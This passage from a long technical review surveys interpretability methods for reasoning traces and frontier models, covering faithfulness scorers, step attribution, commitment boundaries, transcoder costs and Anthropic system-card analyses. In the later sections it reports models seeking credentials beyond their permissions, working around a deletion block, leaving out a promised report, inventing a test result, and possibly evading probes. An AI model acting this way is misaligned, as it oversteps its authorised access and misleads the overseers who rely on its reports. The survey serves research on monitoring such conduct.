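3. It keeps the few tokens with the highest combined scores and traces back from the last of them, counting only the selected tokens as sources.
4. A small neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector.
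5. A second vector represents the written sentence. It comes from the average of the model's own activations in layer 15.
6. The method arranges each set of vectors into a graph of the whole trace and measures the distance between the two graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The researchers tested it on traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. These are the accuracies:

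| | LogicQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without circuits | 57.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| CRV | out of memory | 68.0% | 63.0% | out of memory |
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

CIE-Scorer traces only selected tokens, which makes it practical on datasets where CRV isn't. On an 80 GB GPU, CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. On the other two, CIE-Scorer took 47% and 68% less time than CRV.

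The gains in accuracy are less certain. Every accuracy reported for the circuit-based methods is a whole percentage, which suggests test sets of about 100 traces. With that many traces, sampling error alone could move a score by eight or nine points either way. The researchers claim a gain of 5.4 points on AQuA, but their table shows 3.3. Another table swaps the accuracies for AQuA and HLE-Bio, so which score belongs to which dataset is unclear.

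Choosing tokens by uncertainty alone reduced average accuracy from 75.5% to 65.5%, while choosing them only by the effect of replacing them reduced it to 69.0%. This supports the earlier warning that uncertainty is a poor guide to which tokens matter.

Despite its name, the method compares two descriptions of what happens inside the model. The vectors for the written sentences come from the model's activations, not from the text as a reader would understand it. The edges between sentences depend on the sentences' order and the similarity of their vectors, so they don't show that one sentence influenced another. The method was trained to give small distances to faithful traces and large ones to unfaithful traces, so the distance is a learned score, not an independent measurement of a mismatch.

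The labels are also limited because people assigned them from signs visible in the question and the written reasoning, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. High accuracy therefore shows that the method agrees with human readers, but it can't show that the method detects unfaithful reasoning that looks convincing, such as Haiku's claimed cosine calculation. Internal evidence would be most useful in such cases.

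### Measuring how steps affect later steps

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which estimates how much each reasoning step made each later step more likely. It needs only the model's token probabilities, so it can work without features, transcoders or access to activations.

AttriCoT divides the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences. For each output unit *t*, it fits a linear equation over the units before it:

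*Sₜ* = *γₜ* + Σₛ *βₛₜ* · *zₛ*

*Sₜ* is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit *t*. *zₛ* is 1 if an earlier unit *s* is present and 0 if it has been removed, *βₛₜ* is the importance of *s* for *t*, and *γₜ* is a constant. The method removes one unit at a time, runs the rest of the text through the model, and records the new log-probability of every later unit.

Suppose a sentence has an average log-probability of −0.2 in the full trace and −1.5 when an earlier sentence is missing. The earlier sentence then has an importance of 1.3. The equation is useful when some of AttriCoT's runs remove several units together. If each run removes only one unit, the equation fits these differences exactly and adds nothing to the direct measurements, unless the user also shrinks small scores towards zero.

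Each run gives the effect of one unit on everything after it, so a trace needs one run per unit. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 16,000-token trace with 300 units, the arithmetic would take a few minutes on an H100. Resampling the rest of the trace from every step would take far longer.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five question sets covering maths, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measured how far the log-probability fell. On GSM8K, the total fall was 3–19% larger than with the better version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that measures how removing a sentence changes the whole next-token distribution.

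That test favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity the test measures. Its advantage also nearly disappears on the logic puzzles, where models tend to write longer traces. On those puzzles, AttriCoT ranges from 4% better to slightly worse.

The comparison with language models that only read the trace is more informative. Wei and colleagues asked several models, including one with 120 billion parameters, to rank the earlier units by importance. On GSM8K, the best of these rankings produced only 43–71% of AttriCoT's fall in log-probability. The text of a trace is apparently a poor guide to which steps the model relied on. A version that used less compute by changing attention in only one layer of the model did even worse, at 35–51%.

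Importance scores also show that the model's reliance on the question starts high, falls as the model builds on its own steps, and rises again between the middle and about four fifths of the way through the trace. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model is checking its answer against the question, but they haven't confirmed this.

The main weakness of removing one unit at a time is that it underestimates the importance of redundant units. If a trace contains the number 14 in two places, the model can use either, so removing one has little effect and both seem unimportant. Wei and colleagues also added runs that removed two units, which doubled the compute and improved results on GSM8K by less than 1%. A linear equation can't represent the fact that either unit is enough, however many units the runs remove.

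The scores are also hard to combine along a chain of steps. Each one measures the effect of removing a step while all the other text stays fixed. Removing an early step may only make a later step less likely, but the later step's score measures the effect of removing it entirely, so multiplying the scores doesn't give the early step's effect on the answer.

The results on logic puzzles also leave out some of the hardest traces. Wei and colleagues ran the first 620 puzzles and kept the 564 on which all four models finished their reasoning within the token limit.

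### When the answer stops changing

A simpler question is when the model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, June 2026) investigated this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence, adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recording the model's answer and its confidence.

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, and the questions covered maths, science and logic.

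Confidence usually rises suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The timing depended more on the kind of model than on the kind of question. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%.

Before the boundary, models often had some confidence in other answers and then dropped them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when they included such intermediate guesses and 306 when they went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the models kept writing words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before, so these words are a poor sign that a model has not yet settled on an answer.

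Scalena and colleagues conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they randomly changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025, a harder maths competition:

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changes before the boundary clearly do more damage. But the comparison is uneven, because the trace stops at the boundary when the early numbers are changed, whereas changed later numbers follow a correct first part. Changing half the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of cases, so the model was evidently using that text, even if correct text there only confirmed an answer it had already reached.

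The result also depends partly on hindsight. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest rise in confidence would probably have come later, and so would the boundary. A check that finds no mistake looks useless because it leaves the answer unchanged, although it could have caught a mistake in another trace. Scalena and colleagues also point out that forcing an answer may make a model commit to one it would otherwise have kept reasoning about.

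Their selection of traces limits the conclusions further. They kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. They also dropped traces in which different answers began with the same token, which removed 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

The model's limit was 16,384 tokens, but most traces were much shorter. For gpt-oss-20b, median lengths ranged from about 250 tokens for the simplest group of MATH-500 traces to 7,000 for logic puzzles with many intermediate guesses. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers also left out traces that caused memory errors, without saying how many. The omitted traces were probably among the longest, since long traces need the most memory. The results may not hold for them.

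Finding the boundary this way takes a separate run for every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a small probe on MATH-500 to recognise it from the model's activations as the model writes. The probe also worked on the other sets of questions. Stopping gpt-oss-20b when the probe first fired saved 39% of the reasoning tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting until it fired five times in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The largest saving is given as 55% in the abstract but 35% in the conclusion.

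### What each method can explain

| Method | Unit | Longest traces | Largest model | What it explains | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku graphs | Feature | One short answer | Haiku (size unpublished) | Where one number came from | Comparing three similar prompts |
| CRV | Step | Expressions with up to 10 operators; school maths | 8B | Whether a step is wrong | Automatic labels; two corrections |
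| CIE-Scorer | Sentence | Not reported in tokens | 8B | Whether a trace looks unfaithful | Human labels |
| AttriCoT | Sentence or other chosen unit | Those that finished within the token limit | 14B | Which steps made later ones likelier | Removing top-ranked steps |
| Commitment boundary | Sentence | Up to 16,384 tokens | 26B | When the answer stops changing | Changing numbers on either side |

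None of these methods follows a mechanism from feature to feature through a whole reasoning trace. CRV and CIE-Scorer use features, but they reduce each graph to statistics or a vector and don't connect the features in one step to those in the next. AttriCoT connects steps but can't show what information passed between them. GraphGhost comes closest by joining graphs across sampled tokens, but its tests stopped at 900 tokens. Turn-level graphs cover more text by averaging over the individual steps, so they don't show each one separately.

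Suppose a hint in the prompt shapes a calculation 5,000 tokens later. A full explanation would trace the path from the hint's features to the number the model finally writes, and confirm that path by intervention.

A group could try a partial version with existing tools by finding the commitment boundary, using AttriCoT to list the earlier steps that the boundary sentence depends on, and building feature graphs for about ten tokens in those steps. This search could miss a hint that the model repeated in its reasoning, because removing either copy alone would leave the other in place.

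## Tracing frontier-scale production models

Most of the traces described so far come from small open models, and much less is public about large commercial ones. Anthropic describes some cases in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In early 2026 its researchers used attribution graphs to study Claude Opus 4.6. For several later models, they relied on quicker methods that read what a model represents without tracing how it computes its output.

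### From Haiku to Opus 4.6

The March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues left open whether circuit tracing would work on Anthropic's largest models, since Haiku was a lightweight one.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was the first to draw on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers compared SAE features at different stages of training and found a large increase in the model's awareness of being tested. Two months later, for the Claude Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025), they suppressed the model's representations of being tested and measured how its behaviour changed. Such experiments can show that a concept affects the model's behaviour, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next.

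Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes attribution graphs. The researchers replaced the CLT they had used for Haiku with weakly causal crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse network that reconstructs activations at several layers at once. In the weakly causal kind, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones, as in a CLT. Unlike a CLT, a crosscoder reconstructs the model's activations, as an SAE does, instead of imitating the MLPs.

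Anthropic refers readers to the attention study by Kamath and colleagues for the method. Without transcoders, edges that pass through the MLPs may hold only for the prompt they came from, a drawback that Kamath and colleagues acknowledged and that probably applies here too. Anthropic's description doesn't give the crosscoders' width, their error or any graph scores, so outsiders can't compare the crosscoders with Haiku's CLT.

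The large dictionaries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind described earlier don't trace commercial models. OpenAI's covers a single layer of GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's are for the open Gemma models, not Gemini.

### Two graphs from Opus 4.6

In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. In an initial analysis, the researchers found features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

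The graph suggested a more innocent cause. Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active on the problem text. When the model reported the result, it attended to this feature and to an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, but the "ends in 91" feature had more influence.

Features for deception activated after the model wrote 491. When the researchers then asked the model to continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model reported the wrong output because it attended to the earlier calculation, and that it recognised the discrepancy afterwards.

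The second case is a behaviour that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 but kept writing 48. At one point it wrote that a demon had possessed it. Because of a mistake in the training data, the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Researchers traced one "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. This suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

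Both explanations are plausible, and the second has independent support from the faulty reward. But Anthropic's accounts of the two cases describe no interventions on the features in the graphs. If the explanations are right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature where the model read the problem should make it report 492 in the tool-result case. Suppressing "say 48" should make it settle on 24 in the triangle case. The second graph also explains only why the model wrote 48, not why it kept switching between the two answers.

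Even so, the tool example is a good argument for tracing. The graph pointed to a specific, testable alternative to deliberate lying, which a researcher who saw only the deception features could easily have inferred.

### Reading activations in words

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used activation oracles, which are copies of the model fine-tuned to take in the residual stream at a token and describe it in ordinary language. In the triangle case, the oracle's description for a token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

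In another example, the oracle read the newline after the first line of the carrot couplet, where Haiku had planned its rhyme, and described a children's verse that was probably about a rabbit. This took one reading instead of a graph, but it is weaker evidence of a plan because the oracle is itself a capable language model and could have guessed "rabbit" from information about the carrot. Its description also doesn't show whether the rabbit representation affects the next line.

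Oracles can cover a whole transcript with far less work than building a separate attribution graph for each token. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. Researchers applied an oracle to every token in five such transcripts and found that the model had represented the other language long before it replied. In one transcript, a feature for Russia became active near the start of the user's message.

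An oracle applied to many tokens is also more likely to be wrong about at least one of them. In one test, Anthropic checked 50 tokens per transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if the oracle's description of any token suggested it. If the oracle wrongly suggested awareness on a random 2% of tokens, this rule would flag 64% of transcripts in which the model was unaware. The method is therefore better suited to comparing conditions than to estimating an absolute rate.

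In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic renamed its version of the technique "activation verbalizer" and warned that its output can contain invented details. The card's list of interpretability methods doesn't include attribution graphs. The closest method is a gradient calculation that estimates how much each SAE feature affects the output but doesn't show the chain of steps leading to it.

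Researchers used these tools to study a session in which Mythos Preview had to push a signed change to a code repository but lacked the credentials. The model searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and for persisting after failure were both active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. The active features fit that account, but they don't show that persistence caused the search.

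In the same session, steering to suppress a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model use ordinary methods instead of searching for credentials. Surprisingly, strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model detected the danger and refused. An edge in an attribution graph has one fixed weight, so it can't represent an effect that reverses as a feature gets stronger, and extrapolating from it would predict one of the two results incorrectly.

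### Automated investigators

By July 2026, Anthropic was using another model to do much of the reading. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder, which includes an activation verbalizer, to search transcripts for places where Opus 5's internal representations differed from its written reasoning. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

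In one transcript, Opus 5 had to check expenses and noticed that it might count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would point out the overlap but didn't. The readings at those tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the prompt mentioned a grader. In another transcript, the model worked around a block on deleting data, and the readings suggested that it wrongly believed the user had approved.

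Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the same procedure. One group of findings bears on whether written reasoning is faithful. The model argued at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readings suggested it had already decided. As with the commitment boundary, an early decision doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no effect.

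| Date | Model | Methods | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | Many short prompts, with interventions |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Crosscoders, one-layer SAE, activation oracle | The tool result and answer thrashing, with no intervention described |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | One-layer SAE, steering, activation verbalizer | Not among the listed methods |
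| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Natural language autoencoder | Not used in the analysis of model internals |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Natural language autoencoder | Not used in the analysis of model internals |

The change in methods doesn't show that circuit tracing fails on larger models. Anthropic needs to check thousands of transcripts before a release, and circuit tracing is poorly suited to that because it explains one token at a time. Its researchers may also use graphs in work that doesn't appear in system cards.

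### Whether a laboratory could afford it

Training the CLT in the 80-layer example would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an outside estimate, so the CLT would add only 0.2% to that compute.

Grok 4 is probably much larger than the model in the example, and a larger model needs a wider dictionary. The last two rows of this table use a hypothetical model with 120 layers and a width of 16,384. The figures come from the earlier formulas, with training tokens scaled up from the Haiku run in proportion to the number of features.

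| Replacement | Features | Training FLOP | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 80 layers | 30 million | 9.7 × 10²³ | 0.2% |
| CLT, 80 layers | 100 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| PLTs, 120 layers | 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 21% |
| CLT, 120 layers | 1 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 640% |

The answer therefore depends mostly on the number of features, and nobody knows how many a frontier model needs; a billion may be too many or too few. Scaling results suggested that even Qwen3-8B-Base might need about 90 million features to halve its unexplained variance. A laboratory could easily afford a CLT like the one in the first row, but that CLT might leave too much of the computation in error nodes.

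Memory becomes a problem before compute does. The CLT in the last row would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, and holding it in memory during training would take roughly 250,000 H100s. Its recorded activations would fill about 4 exabytes, or 4 million terabytes, so the researchers would have to stream them. They would also need engineers to build and maintain this system, probably some of the same people who train the company's models.

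Single-layer dictionaries take much less compute and storage to train, which helps explain why Anthropic uses them so often. In the 80-layer example, an SAE with 30 million features on one layer would take about a twentieth of the CLT's compute and 1/160 of its activation storage. The storage is smaller because the SAE trains on one vector per token, while the CLT trains on two from every layer.

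### A new replacement for every model

Laboratories have little time to trace a model before they release it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for Anthropic, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February. Training the CLT in the 80-layer example takes nine days on 2,500 GPUs, so on a similar schedule researchers would have only a few days left to label features, build graphs and run interventions.

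Researchers can save time by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an earlier version of the model. Anthropic trained its SAE for Opus 4.6 on a snapshot from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it collected the activations from early snapshots.

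A feature's function can change even when reconstruction error stays stable. In Mythos Preview, the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. The researchers had difficulty linking changes in behaviour to particular internal representations, and in some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the behaviour. A group that reuses a dictionary should therefore repeat its interventions on the final model, even if the dictionary still fits well.

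The time people need to read graphs limits coverage even more. The automated audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, most with several conversations. If one person spent two hours reading one graph from each investigation, the work would take 8,200 hours, or about four years full-time. At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Haiku, only about a quarter of those graphs would give a satisfying explanation.

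### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which add a step that ordinary transcoders weren't designed for. Such a layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, has 32 experts in each layer and uses four per token. The layer's output is:

output = Σₑ *gₑ* · *Eₑ*(*x*)

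Here *x* is the token's residual stream, *Eₑ*(*x*) is the output of expert *e*, and *gₑ* is the weight the router gives that expert. Experts the router doesn't pick have a weight of zero.

Circuit tracing can keep the graph linear by freezing the router's choices, as it does with attention patterns, but then the graph can't explain those choices. Suppose a layer uses only its top-scoring expert, and expert A scores 2.1 while expert B scores 2.0. One feature contributes 0.2 to A's score. Without that feature, A would score 1.9, so the layer would use B instead, and the output might be very different. A graph with frozen routing would not show this effect.

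In principle, routing should be easier to explain than attention. A typical router scores each expert by multiplying the residual stream by a fixed vector *rₑ*, so the score splits into one term per active feature:

score(*e*) = Σᵢ *aᵢ* · (*rₑ* · *vᵢ*) + terms for the bias and the error

As before, *aᵢ* is a feature's activation and *vᵢ* its decoder vector. With 100 active features, each expert's score has 100 terms, compared with 10,000 for one attention score. A researcher can find out why the router chose expert A over expert B by subtracting B's terms from A's. This method requires features that reconstruct the residual stream, such as those of an SAE or a crosscoder, because transcoder features describe only what the MLPs add to it.

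Training the replacement is harder. A group could train one transcoder to imitate the whole layer, but the layer's output can jump when a small change in the input makes the router pick another expert. A transcoder would need many features to reproduce such jumps. Its average error could also be low even if it imitates rarely used experts poorly.

The alternative is to train a separate transcoder for each expert. Each transcoder would have a simpler function to learn but less data. With four of 32 experts active for each token, an expert processes an eighth of the tokens on average, so 16 billion training tokens would leave only 2 billion for its transcoder. If several experts handle the same concept, each of their transcoders would need its own feature for it, and researchers would have to group these features afterwards.

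The unconfirmed CLT for gpt-oss-20b would be an interesting test of how well a transcoder copes with routing.

Neuron tracing avoids the training problem because the experts' own neurons can serve as nodes. In gpt-oss-20b, 28 of the 32 experts in each layer are inactive on any given token, so a researcher can leave out their neurons without introducing any error. The router's choices still need a separate explanation.

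### Agent sessions

Many of the behaviours in Anthropic's recent system cards occur in long agent sessions, where a model uses tools over many steps. An agent's transcript can easily be as long as the earlier 100,000-token example, which had 23.5 million active features. To study destructive actions by Mythos Preview, researchers cut each transcript off just before the action and let the model continue several times. The same approach would give someone making a graph a specific decision to trace, though the causes could still lie anywhere in the preceding text.

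Some of those causes may not be in the transcript. In one test, Opus 5 could leave notes for its future sessions. A new session starts without the old one's stored activations, so the earlier computation can influence it only through the notes and any files the model changed. To trace a decision back to an earlier session, a researcher would have to find the relevant sentence in a note, then build another graph from the session in which the model wrote it.

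Agent transcripts also contain text that ordinary training data may not cover well, such as tool output, error messages and the model's confused reasoning. A dictionary trained on few agent sessions could fail on this text, as Haiku's CLT did on scrambled letters, so researchers should include such sessions in its training data.

### Who can trace a closed model

Tracing requires a model's weights, or at least access to its activations and gradients. For commercial models, the public can usually get only the output text, sometimes with token probabilities. Those probabilities are enough for a method such as AttriCoT, but not for a feature graph. Outsiders therefore can't rerun Anthropic's analysis of the tool result or try the missing interventions. The published figure for that case shows only a schematic of the graph.

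Outside testers sometimes get early access to models, but not necessarily to their internals. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 for three working days, and the results it shared concern the model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Internal evidence might help here, because it could show whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

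Most researchers have to study open models instead. Lin describes how Anthropic helped other organisations implement its methods, after which four teams split the work of training and comparing eleven transcoder designs. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, released a library for training CLTs on limited hardware. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme supplied the transcoders for Qwen3-4B, so people could compare a reasoning model's features with its written reasoning.

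Work on open models can show whether a method is reliable, but a mechanism in an open model may not exist in a closed one. The rhyming studies found strong evidence of planning in Haiku and much less in Qwen models. Tracing large models is also expensive even when their weights are open. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model with a trillion parameters, but the largest model in the table of released transcoders has 27 billion.

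### Competing expectations

Transcoders may improve until they work on frontier models. Training has already become faster, but wider dictionaries have brought only slow gains. Anthropic's use of crosscoders for Opus 4.6 suggests that the cross-layer transcoder may not be the final design.

Neuron tracing could make that question less important, because researchers could start on a new model as soon as they had its weights. This would be a major advantage for a laboratory with two weeks before a release. But it is still uncertain whether people or software can interpret the neurons of the largest models.

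Others expect researchers to rely mostly on tools that need fewer resources. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten describes how early enthusiasm for sparse features faded by 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, features that seemed clear turned out to be vague, and in practical applications such as lie detection, sparse features generally did no better than simpler methods. According to this account, researchers gave up on finding a single best technique and now use a mixture. That fits Anthropic's system cards well, but the account exaggerates how far researchers have moved away from circuits, since much of the work on tracing attention, neurons and long conversations dates from late 2025 and 2026.

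The linear probe is the simplest of the tools that need less compute. Researchers average a model's activations over many examples of a concept to get a direction, then check how closely new activations match it. Running a probe takes very little compute, so a company could apply it to every conversation. But it only detects concepts that someone thought to look for, and it can miss a concept that the model represents differently in a new context. Astral Codex Ten warns that training a model to avoid triggering a probe may only teach it to represent the concept in another way. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview.

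Verbalizers can find concepts that nobody specified in advance, but they are harder to check than probes. When Mythos 5.1 wrote that it had tested a game strategy, the readings indicated that it had invented the result. Researchers could confirm this because the model had no tool for running code. They had no similar way to check the reading that Opus 5 expected a lenient grader. To find out whether that expectation made the model leave out its note about the receipt, they would have to change the representation of the expectation and see whether the note returned, or trace the omission back to that representation.
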